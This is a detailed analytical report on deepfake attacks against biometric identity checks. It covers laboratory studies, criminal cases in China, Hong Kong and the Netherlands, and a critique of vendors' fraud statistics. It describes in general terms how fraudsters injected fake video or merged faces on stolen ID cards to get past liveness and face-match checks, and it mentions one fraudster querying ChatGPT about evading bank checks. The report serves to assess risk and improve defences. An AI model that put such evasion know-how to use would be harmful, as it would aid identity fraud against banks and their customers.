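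News coverage of the study concentrated on a success rate of 99% after six attempts. Nobody observed this. Kassis and Hengartner calculated it from the success rate for a single attempt, which for the weakest combination of systems works out at about 57%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.57)⁶ ≈ 99%

The researchers justified the assumption by noting that an attacker could use many recordings and many ways of generating speech. But attempts on the same victim may succeed or fail together, like a laboratory's repeated attempts with one mask. If they always do, six attempts are no better than one and the figure stays at 57%.

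Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* gives much lower success rates for Amazon's service, 10% for one attempt and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. The paper calculates similar rates for Voice ID combined with one of the research detectors. With the other detectors, the calculated success rate after six attempts ranges from about 10% to 96%, so a single figure for "voice authentication" is not very informative.

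### How vendors and authorities responded

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors, who acknowledged them. One vendor then announced a project on deepfake detection, according to Penn State's *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology*. Amazon added a spoofing detector to Voice ID after hearing from Kassis and Hengartner, who left testing it to future work.

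Vendors were less receptive to Sensity's findings, according to its chief executive, Giorgio Patrini. He told Biometric Update that Sensity had informed the vendors several months before publication, and that they played down or dismissed the results. They usually argued, he said, that their clients "would not be interested in seeing it fixed". This is only Sensity's side, and vendors might reasonably distrust a competitor's test of their products. If Patrini's account is accurate, though, the vendors knew about the weakness and judged that nobody would pay to remove it, so a warning alone wouldn't have led to a defence.

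The German authorities reacted fastest. The services' supervisory authorities received the Chaos Computer Club's information at the start of the week in which the club published its findings. By Wednesday, gematik, the national agency for digital health, had prohibited Video-Ident throughout its network until further notice.

But they had been warned for years. The federal cybersecurity agency and data protection authorities had criticised the method, and in 2020 the federal data protection commissioner declared it inadmissible for access to health data that needed very high protection. According to erdgeist, the government answered that it knew of no concrete security incident. But nobody had noticed Tschirsich's attack, so others could have gone unnoticed too.

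After the ban, patients who wanted to sign up for digital health services had to go to an insurer's branch or a post office. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained that gematik had blocked every provider without notice instead of approaching those with suspected weaknesses. In December of the same year, Nect (2022), a Hamburg identification company, announced that health insurers could again use its biometric method to register people for their online services. In 2025 gematik approved a different procedure from Nect, according to Biometric Update's *Nect brings biometric identification to German healthcare system*. This procedure reads the chip in the identity document and adds a video selfie, so it relies less on how a document looks on camera.

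Gematik's decision covered only the health network. Banks and phone companies also accepted Video-Ident, and a health agency had no power over them.

### Do the weaknesses persist?

No one seems to have publicly repeated the 2022 face tests on commercial services in 2025 or 2026. Deepfakes have improved since 2022, but vendors have also had four years to add defences against injection, so the old success rates could now be too high or too low.

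The closest recent test used a checker that the researchers had built themselves. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two publicly available face-swap tools to appear as someone else in the other 72. The checker asked for a random series of actions and inspected the video for signs of forgery. It missed 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

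That is a much lower miss rate than Li and colleagues found. But with only 72 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 8.5%, or higher if attempts by the same volunteer tend to succeed or fail together. The volunteers were all from the same broad ethnic group, and the researchers dropped sessions that ran out of time. A bank that rejected one genuine customer in nine would probably loosen the settings.

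Firc and colleagues found that the detector separated attacks from genuine sessions better when people performed the requested actions. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 while people sat still and 0.99 while they performed the actions. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that requested movements add little. A live face swap can copy a movement, so confirming that the movement took place doesn't help much, but movement can expose flaws in the image to a detector that checks for them.

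Even here, the benefit depended on the attack. Swaps from one of the tools were harder to detect when the person performed one category of action than when they sat still, although earlier researchers had reported that this category was effective. The evidence is tentative because it comes from six people and several comparisons, but it fits the pattern in the older studies.

Other recent sources suggest that people in the field don't consider the problem solved. In 2026 the World Economic Forum was still urging providers to invest in stronger detection of injection attacks and fraud teams to stress-test their checks regularly. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a threat that generative AI has expanded, and examines how the phone moves during a selfie for evidence beyond the face image. Entrust is more optimistic about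 active checks. It claims that active liveness detection with properly random requests can cut successful fraud attempts to well below 0.1% in controlled deployments, but also that liveness detection alone is insufficient. None of these sources measures the services that failed in 2022.

### How realistic the attacks were

The researchers had an easier job than a criminal in several ways. Li and colleagues sent most of their fakes directly to the vendors, which avoided any protection in a customer's app. In the four public apps, the volunteers had set up the accounts themselves and weren't going to report a suspicious login. Tschirsich also had a willing test subject. For attacks through a banking app, Kassis and Hengartner assumed that the attacker already had the victim's PIN, if the bank required one.

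Real-world conditions can also weaken an attack that works well in the laboratory. The most robust detector in the voice study accepted 11.6% of the altered speech when the researchers supplied it directly, but only 6% when it came over a telephone line.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many tries the service allows. If a service accepts 40% of deepfakes and blocks applicants after one failure, an attacker gets in 40% of the time, but with three independent tries this rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³). Researchers could repeat their attempts without losing anything, while a criminal who failed might lose a stolen identity that cost money to acquire. None of the face tests included an attempt to take money out of an account, so they didn't test the bank's later fraud checks.

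In other respects the researchers were at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues allowed themselves one photograph per victim, though a criminal can often find more, and they limited how fast they queried the services. They also had to spread their effort over many vendors, whereas a criminal group needs only one service that works and can work on it for months. If deepfakes succeed 56% of the time at one vendor and over 95% at another, a group that knows this will target the second, and the average across vendors will be lower than its success rate.

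## Court, police and incident reports of defeated checks

The researchers in those studies had their victims' consent and stole nothing, but court and police records cover people who attacked similar checks for money. Only a few cases are well documented, and in several of them it is hard to tell which part of the check failed.

### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

In the earliest of these cases, Shanghai prosecutors said a criminal group had fooled the face check on a government tax platform so that its shell company could issue fake invoices to clients, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Businesses in China use invoices from the State Taxation Administration, which help the authorities track payments and catch tax evasion.

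The group injected video made from photographs, in which the faces seemed to nod, blink and open their mouths. The platform probably used active liveness detection, since the group would have had little reason to add these movements unless the platform asked for them. If so, the group defeated a liveness check as well as a face match.

The Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the case on 30 March 2021, and The Star (2021) carried the story in English the next day. The prosecutors had already posted a notice in January, in which they said that the two defendants, surnamed Wu and Zhou, had been operating since 2018. The public may therefore have learned of the attack as much as three years after it began. But it is unclear from the reports whether the pair used fake video from the start, so 2018 is only the earliest year in which they could have defeated the face check.

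The size of the loss is also uncertain. The usual figure of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) is the value of the fake invoices, but Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* described it as money the pair allegedly "netted". Buyers use fake invoices to reduce their tax, and won't pay more for an invoice than it saves them. If the invoices saved their buyers 10% of the face value (an invented rate), the state lost 50 million yuan and the sellers earned less than 50 million. None of the reports gives the state's loss or the sellers' earnings, or explains how the authorities discovered the fraud.

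### Identity cards in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police have described three groups that used other people's identity cards to get past remote checks. The first operated from September 2022 to July 2023. It used cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and submit up to 90 loan applications, according to The Standard. Four of the loan applications succeeded, yielding a total of HK$200,000 (about $26,000), and police arrested six people.

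The lenders asked for a scan of the identity document and a selfie taken in real time. The South China Morning Post reports that the group used AI-generated images in at least 20 of the loan applications. Fox News, which gives a lower count of 20 bank accounts, reports that only one of those applications succeeded, for about $8,937. If four loans succeeded in all, the other three came from the roughly 70 applications without generated images.

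The second group became known in April 2025, when police arrested eight people. They had allegedly used at least 21 identity cards that the owners had reported lost to apply for bank accounts 44 times. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, 30 of these applications succeeded. For half of those, the group had used AI to merge a scammer's face with the cardholder's, and for the other half it had simply replaced the photograph on the card with one of the scammer.

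Police announced the third case in October 2025. The South China Morning Post dates the crimes to between September 2024 and April 2025. According to The Standard, this group also merged faces on lost cards, and it opened 19 accounts from 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms. The dates and methods resemble those of the second group, and it is unclear from the reports whether the two were connected, so adding the accounts together might count some twice.

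| Group | Applications | Number made | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to July 2023 | Loans, with generated images | at least 20 | 1 (5%) |
| September 2022 to July 2023 | Loans, without generated images | about 70 | 3 (4%) |
| Arrests in April 2025 | Bank accounts | 44 | 30 (68%) |
| September 2024 to April 2025 | Accounts at banks and payment platforms | 23 | 19 (83%) |

In these cases, the first two rows come closest to measuring misuse uplift, and they show almost none. But the numbers are far too small to rule out a real difference in either direction, and the group may have reserved the generated images for the lenders with the strictest checks.

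The rise from 5% to 83% doesn't show that deepfakes got better, because the first group was applying for loans and the later groups were mostly applying to open accounts. The loan applicants had to supply proof of income and address as well as a face, and a lender has more reason to be suspicious than a bank opening an empty account.

The second group's figures can't show how much AI helped either, because police didn't say how many of the 44 applications used each method. If 20 used merged faces and 24 used plain replacements, the success rates would be 75% with AI and 63% without it. If those numbers were swapped, plain replacements would have the higher rate. The figures do show that at least 15 applications succeeded without a merged face.

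### A live person with a false card

In the two later Hong Kong cases, the groups had altered the photographs on the identity cards, although news reports usually describe the cases as defeats of facial recognition. A scammer whose own face is on the card can take an ordinary selfie. Even a perfect liveness detector and a perfect face matcher would accept him, because he is a live person in front of the camera and his face matches the card. The document authenticity check should have stopped him.

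Hong Kong's banks had little to compare the cards with. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks cannot verify the faces of all the city's residents. *LCQ13*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator on 3 June 2026, describes a planned remedy that also concerns the document. The customer's phone reads the chip in the identity card, and the service compares the data with immigration records. The banking regulator wants to start testing this system for remote account opening before the end of 2026.

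The same answer gives the most reliable figures for the loss in the third case. The 19 accounts led to loan and credit card applications involving about HK$220,000 (roughly $28,000). Police also connected the group to more than HK$190 million in laundered money, nearly 900 times as much. That money passed through "stooge accounts", whose holders were among the 23 people police arrested. Real people seem to have opened these accounts or lent them to the group, so most or all of the HK$190 million probably did not involve a defeated face check. A report on the second case mentions losses of over HK$1.5 billion, which also appear to include other frauds.

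### The ABN AMRO accounts

The ABN AMRO case is the best documented because it went to trial in open court and Dutch reporters covered the hearing and the verdict. In 2025, a man opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at the bank, one of the largest in the Netherlands. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* reports that he used doctored images of his own face, along with identity documents from social media and from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat.

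He was caught because one application mistakenly paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. According to *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by Brightside, which sells fraud-awareness training, the software had accepted the match and a human reviewer noticed the problem. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. iProov (2026), which sells liveness detection, puts the number at 46, as the prosecutors did at the trial.

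The defendant told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. He disputed who had made the images but seems to have accepted that somebody had generated them with AI, which makes this stronger evidence of a deepfake than a police statement alone.

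According to Brightside, the man had also asked ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how someone might get around the checks, though he made the images with other software. It is unclear from the reports whether the answers helped him.

On 17 June 2026, the court sentenced the man, then 34, to thirty months in prison, six of them suspended, as prosecutors had asked. Van Dijke (2026), in *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*, reported the judgment that day for the Dutch news service RTL Z. The public broadcaster NOS did too, and the news aggregator Drimble reproduces its opening lines in *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). At the trial, the court had expected to rule on 31 March, so reports give both dates.

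Two other figures changed between the trial and the verdict. NOS gives the number of accounts as 47. Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation for the bank, but the court ordered him to pay just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). The coverage doesn't explain either change.

The compensation works out at less than €300 per account, and it leaves out most of the harm. According to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), criminals used the accounts for, among other things, "bank helpdesk fraud", in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move money. None of the reports gives those victims' losses or the total amount of criminal money that passed through the accounts.

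The ABN AMRO case probably led to another arrest on 28 October 2026, when police detained a 38-year-old man from Almere on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and money laundering. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* doesn't name the bank, but it reports that a co-suspect received a sentence of two and a half years in June, which fits the ABN AMRO case. It also reports that the bank had gone to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false document. Anyone counting deepfake frauds from headlines could easily mistake this arrest for evidence of a second attack on a Dutch bank.

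### Did ABN AMRO test for liveness?

The press reports describe only a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. ABN AMRO's *Providing your ID*, a page for existing customers, lists the same two steps and doesn't mention a liveness test. When the bank first offered sign-up by phone, it asked for a selfie, photographs of the document and a payment of one cent, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*.

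This suggests the bank didn't use active liveness detection. It could still have used the passive kind, which wouldn't need to appear in a page of instructions. Brightside claims the bank's process was weak at establishing whether a live person was present, but that is an inference from the fraud's success. Brightside also says public reports don't show how the man delivered the selfies.

At least three explanations are possible. The bank may have had no liveness detection, in which case the fraud is evidence only about face matching and document checks. It may have had passive detection that missed the doctored selfies, which would make this a rare public example of a large bank's liveness check failing dozens of times. Or the man may have altered the documents to match his own face, as the groups in Hong Kong did, and passed the liveness check by showing his real face. Until the bank or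 the court publishes more, it would be a mistake to count the case as a defeat of liveness detection.

A recent Chinese case looks more like a defeated liveness check, though far less is known about it. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a university student in Changsha who used AI-generated moving faces to get past facial recognition on payment platforms. The fraud took over 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) from victims' bank accounts, and a court sent the student to prison. Moving faces would be most useful against a check that looks for signs of life. The source is an AI-written summary in an incident database, and it doesn't say when the crime happened or how the authorities discovered it.

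### Deepfakes that deceived employees

The largest loss in these reports involved no customer identity check. In January 2024, people posing as senior officers of a multinational company in Hong Kong made video calls to an employee and asked for transfers to various bank accounts. The company had lost about HK$200 million ($26 million) in 15 transfers by the time police heard about it on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). It was later identified as Arup, a British engineering firm.

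Arup lost a thousand times as much as the first Hong Kong group obtained in loans. In a total for "deepfake fraud", this one incident would hide all the account-opening cases. But the callers never faced a liveness check, and the employee had the authority to make the transfers, so better selfie checks at Hong Kong's banks would not have exposed the fake executives.

A 2023 forecast that deepfakes would cost a company tens of millions of dollars came true within a year, with Arup's loss. That loss isn't evidence for a forecast that defeated liveness checks would cost a company as much.

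### How far the cases can be generalised

A well-documented case proves that an attack is possible and gives a date by which criminals were using it, although others may have started earlier. In May 2024, the Dutch finance minister told parliament that a deepfake attack on a face check, which a newspaper had reported, had not taken place in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024). He may well have been right about that one incident. But a year later ABN AMRO reported a fraud of its own to the police. It had found the fraud only because a man had used a woman's document, and without that mistake the Netherlands might still have had no known case.

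Evidence from criminals who got caught is skewed towards frauds that contained a mistake, lasted a long time or involved enough people for one of them to attract attention. A careful person who opens two accounts and stops may never appear in any record. Banks can learn from the recorded cases which signs gave real frauds away, but these were the frauds that were easiest to find.

Cases can't show how common the attacks are, either. Suppose five gangs come to light in a year. There were ten in total if police catch half of all gangs, and 500 if they catch one in a hundred. We couldn't work out which is closer to the truth from the details of those five. If ten gangs came to light the next year, the rise could mean more crime or better policing.

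The success rates from Hong Kong have a similar weakness. They come from actual counts of attempts and successes, which is unusual, but only for groups that police traced. The rates would look too high if investigators missed applications that a bank rejected without recording an attack, and too low if they missed accounts that nobody has connected to the groups. Counts from inside an institution, such as the one the security company Group-IB published, avoid some of these problems but introduce others.

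The word "deepfake" is also an unreliable indication of how the images were made. Newspapers used it for the second Hong Kong group, although half of the group's successes involved only a replaced photograph. In Dutch headlines about the same set of images, NOS wrote that the ABN AMRO defendant had falsified photographs, while the newspaper De Stentor called them deepfake photos. A court can decide whether a defendant committed fraud without finding out what software produced each picture. None of the reports on these cases describes a forensic examination of the images.

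Estimating misuse uplift also requires knowing how much identity fraud criminals commit without AI. The Hong Kong legislator Carmen Kan asked the government for the main methods of identity theft over three years, with the number of cases and the losses. In its June 2026 answer, the government said that police keep no breakdown of methods across all cases. The banking regulator and the credit reference agencies don't count the cases in which identity theft damages someone's credit record either. Official records therefore can't show whether deepfakes have increased identity fraud or replaced older methods, even in Hong Kong, which has the most detailed police accounts of these attacks.

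## What vendors' and authorities' fraud figures can show

The court and police records cover only a handful of groups, too few to show how common these attacks are. Companies that sell identity checks see far more attacks, and they publish most of the statistics on deepfake fraud. The most quoted figures come from four publications: Entrust's *2026 Identity Fraud Report*, iProov's *Crime-as-a-Service Networks Drive Explosive Surge in Digital Injection Attacks* (2025), a release by Sumsub (2025), and Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026). The first three companies sell identity checks, and Group-IB helps institutions find fraud.

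| Figure | Who counted | What they counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes in one in five biometric fraud attempts | Entrust | Suspected deepfakes | All suspected biometric fraud |
| Injection attacks up 40% | Entrust | Suspected injection attacks | The year before |
| Up 2,665% in 2024 | iProov | One kind of injection attack | The year before |
| "Sophisticated" fraud up 180% in 2025 | Sumsub | Fraud that combines several techniques | Its share of identity fraud the year before |
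| 8,065 attempts | Group-IB | Deepfake photographs in loan applications to one institution | Nothing |

The companies refer to "attempts" and "attacks", but they could count only the ones they detected. None of the figures separates out the attacks that succeeded.

### One in five of what?

Entrust's data cover more than a billion identity checks between September 2024 and September 2025. The "one in five" is the deepfake share of the biometric fraud that Entrust suspected, which is a small part of those checks. Most of the other suspected biometric fraud consisted of presentation attacks. The deepfake share can rise because deepfakes become more common or because other attacks become rarer. If a company flags 100 attempts one year and 50 the next, and ten are deepfakes each year, the share doubles from 10% to 20%.

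The share also depends on which products Entrust's customers buy. According to Entrust, its still-selfie product attracts more low-tech attempts, and the product that asks people to move attracts more deepfakes. If customers switched to the motion product, the overall share of deepfakes could rise even if it stayed the same within each product.

Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks* reports a 58% increase in deepfaked selfies. This figure may come from Entrust's chart for the still-selfie product, where deepfakes appear to rise from about 5% to 8% of suspected fraud, an increase of roughly 60%. If so, the 58% also describes a change in share, and deepfakes were still a small minority of the suspected fraud on that product.

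The 40% rise in injection attacks is better founded, because Entrust's chart shows them as a percentage of checks. The monthly rate was between about 0.1% and 0.4%. But Entrust's *Is AI outsmarting you?* (2026) describes the same chart as a step up in late 2023 and 2024, followed by "sustained stabilisation". A step followed by a plateau can produce a large annual increase. Suppose the rate is 0.15% for seven months and 0.30% for the next seventeen. The first year averages 0.21% and the second 0.30%, a rise of 41%, although the rate hasn't changed in the last seventeen months.

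Attack growth looks much larger in raw counts than in attacks per check. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reports that, in the year to August 2026, the number of injection attacks rose by 224% and the rate by 40%. If both figures cover the same checks, Entrust carried out about 2.3 times as many as the year before (3.24 ÷ 1.40). Even at the old rate, the additional checks would then account for more than half of the extra attacks.

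Entrust's deepfake counts are inconsistent between editions. For 2024, Biometric Update reported one deepfake every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. Entrust now reports one every three minutes, or about 175,000 a year, and calls this a 165% increase on the previous year. That would make the previous year's total about 66,000, well below the 2024 figure, although Entrust was publicizing a rise in deepfakes at the time. The gap is too large to be due to rounding. Entrust may have changed its definition, its detectors or the set of customers it counts.

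The choice of base year can make a fall look like a rise. In 2025, digital forgeries (edited images of genuine documents) made up 35% of the document fraud Entrust saw. Biometric Update reported this as an increase from "a 29 percent average in 2024". The yearly shares in Entrust's newer report are 13.6% for 2022, 16.7% for 2023, 57.5% for 2024 and 34.8% for 2025. The first three average 29%, so Biometric Update seems to have compared 2025 with the average for 2022 to 2024. From 2024 to 2025, the share fell by nearly 23 percentage points.

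### The 2,665% rise

The 2,665% figure comes from iProov's February 2025 release and covers one kind of injection attack, in which an app on the attacker's phone replaces the camera's video with false video. It doesn't measure deepfakes or identity fraud in general.

A rise of 2,665% multiplies a count by 27.65, so it could mean that 4 attacks became about 111 or that 40,000 became about 1.1 million. The release doesn't give the counts, but iProov published clues to them later that year. iProov (2025) describes the activity in 2023 as "limited probing attempts" and puts the peak, in the second quarter of 2024, at 785 detected incidents a week. *Threat Intelligence Key Trends 2025* (iProov, 2025) specifies that this was the count for a single week.

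If the percentage compares yearly totals from the same data, the base was small, with iProov detecting between 28 and about 1,500 of these attacks in 2023. The lower bound comes from dividing the peak week's 785 attacks by 27.65, since 2024 had at least that many. If every week of 2024 had been as busy as the peak, the year's total would have been about 41,000, and dividing that by 27.65 gives the upper bound.

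Attacks of this kind became much more common in iProov's data, and a bank would want to know that. But when a company tracks many kinds of attack, the fastest-growing one usually barely existed a year earlier. If the company puts that attack's growth rate in the headline, the figure will be enormous almost every year.

The following year's release, iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026), led with injection attacks on Apple's mobile devices. Compared with the same periods of 2024, these rose by 14% in the first half of 2025, by 1,151% in the second half, and by 741% over the full year. The release again gives no counts, and it doesn't update the 2,665% figure. iProov had already noticed fewer of the attacks behind that figure in late 2024. They may have declined further or come back, but readers can't track them from year to year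 using the headline figures.

### Sumsub's falling total and rising share

Sumsub reported that identity fraud fell from 2024 to 2025 while "sophisticated" fraud rose. It defines sophisticated fraud as coordinated attacks that use several advanced techniques within one verification attempt. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Fraud Shifts to Complex Schemes, Agentic AI Scams Expected to Surge*, the overall identity fraud rate was 2.0% in 2023, 2.6% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. The sophisticated share of that fraud rose from 10% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, a 180% increase.

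If the fraud rate is a share of all checks, one can multiply the two to see what happened per 100,000 checks.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identity fraud | 2,600 | 2,200 | −15% |
| "Sophisticated" fraud | 260 | 616 | +137% |
| Other identity fraud | 2,340 | 1,584 | −32% |

Sophisticated fraud therefore still rose by 137% relative to the number of checks. Sumsub's definition covers any combination of advanced techniques, so this fraud wasn't all deepfakes. The definition also leaves room for judgement about what counts as advanced, and a detector that picks up more signs of fraud in each attempt will put more attempts in the category.

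Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* puts deepfakes at 11% of first-party fraud, which Sumsub defines as fraud by the verified user. Entrust's one-in-five figure is a share of biometric fraud attempts, so the two figures can't be used to check each other.

### One institution and 8,065 attempts

Group-IB's figure is easier to interpret because it comes from one financial institution, where people used AI-generated photographs in loan applications. Group-IB linked the attempts to 88 devices, or about 92 attempts per device. A few groups could have made all of the attempts.

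The investigators also identified 5,702 fraudulent accounts. Group-IB doesn't report how many of those accounts received a loan, so this isn't a count of successful frauds. It doesn't give the total number of applications either. The 8,065 attempts could have been 8% of 100,000 applications or 0.08% of 10 million.

The dates are unclear too. The white paper places the 8,065 attempts between January and August 2025, but then dates 1,618 "of those attempts" to September through December 2024. If the larger number covers all twelve months, detections averaged about 400 a month in late 2024 and 800 a month in 2025. If the 1,618 were additional, the 2025 average was about 1,000. Group-IB emphasises that 80% of the attempts came in the later part of the period. On the first reading, that part was eight of the twelve months, so a steady rate would have put 67% of the attempts there.

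Detected attempts at least doubled on either reading, but the number of new devices fell from 64 in November 2024 to 2 in December, just after Group-IB introduced new detection methods, and stayed low apart from a few spikes. Group-IB treats the rise in attempts as evidence of growing criminal interest and the drop in new devices as evidence that its defences worked. Both could be true if fewer attackers were trying more often. But the new methods may also have caught attempts that the old ones would have missed, so some of the recorded increase may be due to better detection.

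Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* described the attempts more specifically, as injection attacks on the institution's liveness checks. TechRadar mentioned them in the same sentence as "verified global losses" of $347 million. Group-IB's white paper links that figure to a report by another company, Resemble AI, but a reader of TechRadar's sentence could easily conclude that Group-IB had verified the losses.

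Repeated attempts can also produce high fraud percentages. The headline of Lim (2025), *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes*, reports that over 70% of new enrolment attempts at "some firms" were fake. Those firms were presumably not typical, since Entrust's suspected fraud rate for 2025 was 1.5% at traditional banks and 6.6% at cryptocurrency companies. A share as high as 70% doesn't require many fraudsters. If 100 real customers apply once each and one gang tries 250 times, 71% of the attempts are fake.

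### Why better detection raises the count

A vendor's annual report will omit attacks that fool the detector unless somebody finds them later. The number of attacks detected is the total number of attacks multiplied by the share that the detector catches, and the vendor normally knows only the number detected.

In an invented example, a vendor's detector catches half of 1,000 attacks in one year. The table shows two possible outcomes for the following year.

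| | Attacks | Share detected | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Second year, with a better detector | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Second year, with more and better attacks | 2,000 | 25% | 500 | 1,500 |

With the better detector, the vendor reports 80% more attacks, although 80% fewer get through. With more and better attacks, the vendor reports no change, although three times as many get through. The published figure is most misleading when deepfakes are improving quickly, which is also when forecasters most need it.

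iProov makes a similar point in its iProov's *Threat Intelligence Report 2025* under the name "Low Attack Rate Paradox". A sudden drop in attacks may mean that the defences are working or that attackers have got in unnoticed. This is correct, but it also means that hardly any figure could persuade a customer that it needs less protection. A high rate shows that the threat is serious, and a low one might mean that the customer is missing it.

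Blocking can also raise the count. A fraudster who gets through on the first attempt has no reason to try again, but one who fails may try ten more times, and each failure adds to the total.

False alarms also push the figures up. Entrust's charts show "suspected" fraud, and injection attacks are rare enough for a few mistakes to matter. If a detector wrongly flagged one genuine customer in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a suspected rate of 0.1%, a third of the roughly 0.3% that Entrust saw in many months. Liveness detectors often make more errors than that. The typical system that Howard and colleagues tested rejected 1.4% of genuine users even in good light. Entrust may confirm its suspicions in other ways, which would make the problem smaller.

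The same ambiguity affects claims about success. In its 2026 report, Entrust credits its active liveness product with "a fraud rate of less than 0.1%". Fraud rates elsewhere in the report count suspected fraud, so the figure could mean that few fraudsters try the product, or that it detects few of those who do. In its later paper, Entrust presents the figure as the rate of successful fraud attempts, which it could know only if it knew about the attacks it missed.

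### What official figures add

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, has different information because banks must report suspicious activity to it, including activity they discover after an account is open. In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN (2024) described an increase since 2023 in reports of suspected deepfakes but gave no number.

The alert is useful mainly because it covers frauds that succeeded. According to FinCEN, criminals had opened accounts with identities they were suspected of creating with generative AI, and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Banks often found the fakes when they reviewed a customer's account-opening documents a second time. The first check had missed these fakes, so a count of its detections would have left them out.

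The alert is mostly about false identity documents, and it doesn't separate applicants who beat a liveness check from those who only needed a convincing picture of a driving licence. The reports also depend on a bank's suspicion that AI was involved, which may be wrong.

Future counts may be easier to make but harder to compare with earlier ones. FinCEN asked banks to include a key term in any report connected with the alert so that it could find those reports. Banks that have just read a list of warning signs will probably also look harder for deepfakes and use the term more freely. If the number of reports containing the term rises after November 2024, some of the rise will come from the alert.

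National fraud statistics cover far more money, but they are even less specific. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, groups losses by how the money moved or what story the victim believed. Cifas, whose members share records of fraud, has a category for identity fraud, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has one for identity theft. In their annual reports for 2024, none of the three separately counted fraud that got past a face check.

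The figures allow a rough comparison for 2024, the year of iProov's 2,665% rise. iProov also reported a 300% rise in face-swap attacks that year, and Sumsub's fraud rate rose by 30%. Cifas recorded about 5% more identity fraud than in 2023. British losses to payment fraud were almost unchanged, at about £1.17 billion. The losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion, but the largest category was investment fraud, in which victims usually send the money themselves.

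Total losses therefore didn't rise in step with the attacks that vendors reported. This is good evidence that deepfakes weren't transforming fraud as a whole in 2024, but weak evidence about deepfakes in account opening, because a small category can grow very fast without changing the total much. If such fraud had cost British victims £1 million in 2023 and 27 times as much in 2024, the extra £26 million would have been about 2% of all losses, too little to notice in the national figures.

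### How a few answers can produce billions

When nobody has counted the losses, researchers often survey a sample of people or companies and scale up the reported losses to the whole population. *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft, explains why this goes wrong.

In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one of them claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the national estimate, even if the person misremembered, misunderstood the question or made it up. Errors in the other direction can't cancel out such an overstatement, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Even if everyone answers honestly, a few victims account for most of the money lost, so the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one of them.

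Yes-or-no questions are safer because one company's answer can't change the result much. In Sumsub's survey, 40% of companies reported being victims of fraud in 2025. About 300 companies responded, so one false answer would change that figure by about a third of a percentage point. The figure may still be wrong if companies that have suffered fraud are more likely to respond.

An average amount of money doesn't have this protection. Entrust reports, from a survey it ran with Docusign, that organisations with robust identity checks save an average of $8 million a year. It then combines this figure with its own data to estimate that more than $5.5 billion of fraud was prevented in 2025, which is about $8 million multiplied by 690 customers. In a survey of 500 organisations, one respondent who claimed savings of $2 billion would raise the average by $4 million. After the same multiplication,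 that one answer would add nearly $2.8 billion to the total.

An estimate can also rest on data from a single bank. In 2024, Group-IB investigated an Indonesian institution and found over 1,000 cases of deepfake fraud among 2 million users, a rate of 0.05%. It applied this rate to the 166.2 million Indonesians it considered eligible for loans, which gave 83,100 cases, and assumed an average fraudulent loan of $5,000. From these figures, it estimated potential losses of $138.5 million over three months.

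The product of those numbers is $415.5 million. The published figure is exactly a third of that, so somebody may have divided a three-month total by three without changing the label. The assumptions are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The calculation treats every eligible adult as a customer of a bank like this one, and every detected attempt as a loan paid out in full. The bank had also asked for help because it had found a deepfake fraud, so it probably wasn't typical. If the average bank had a tenth of its fraud rate and one attempt in ten led to a loan, the corrected total would fall to about $4.2 million.

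### The case for using vendors' figures

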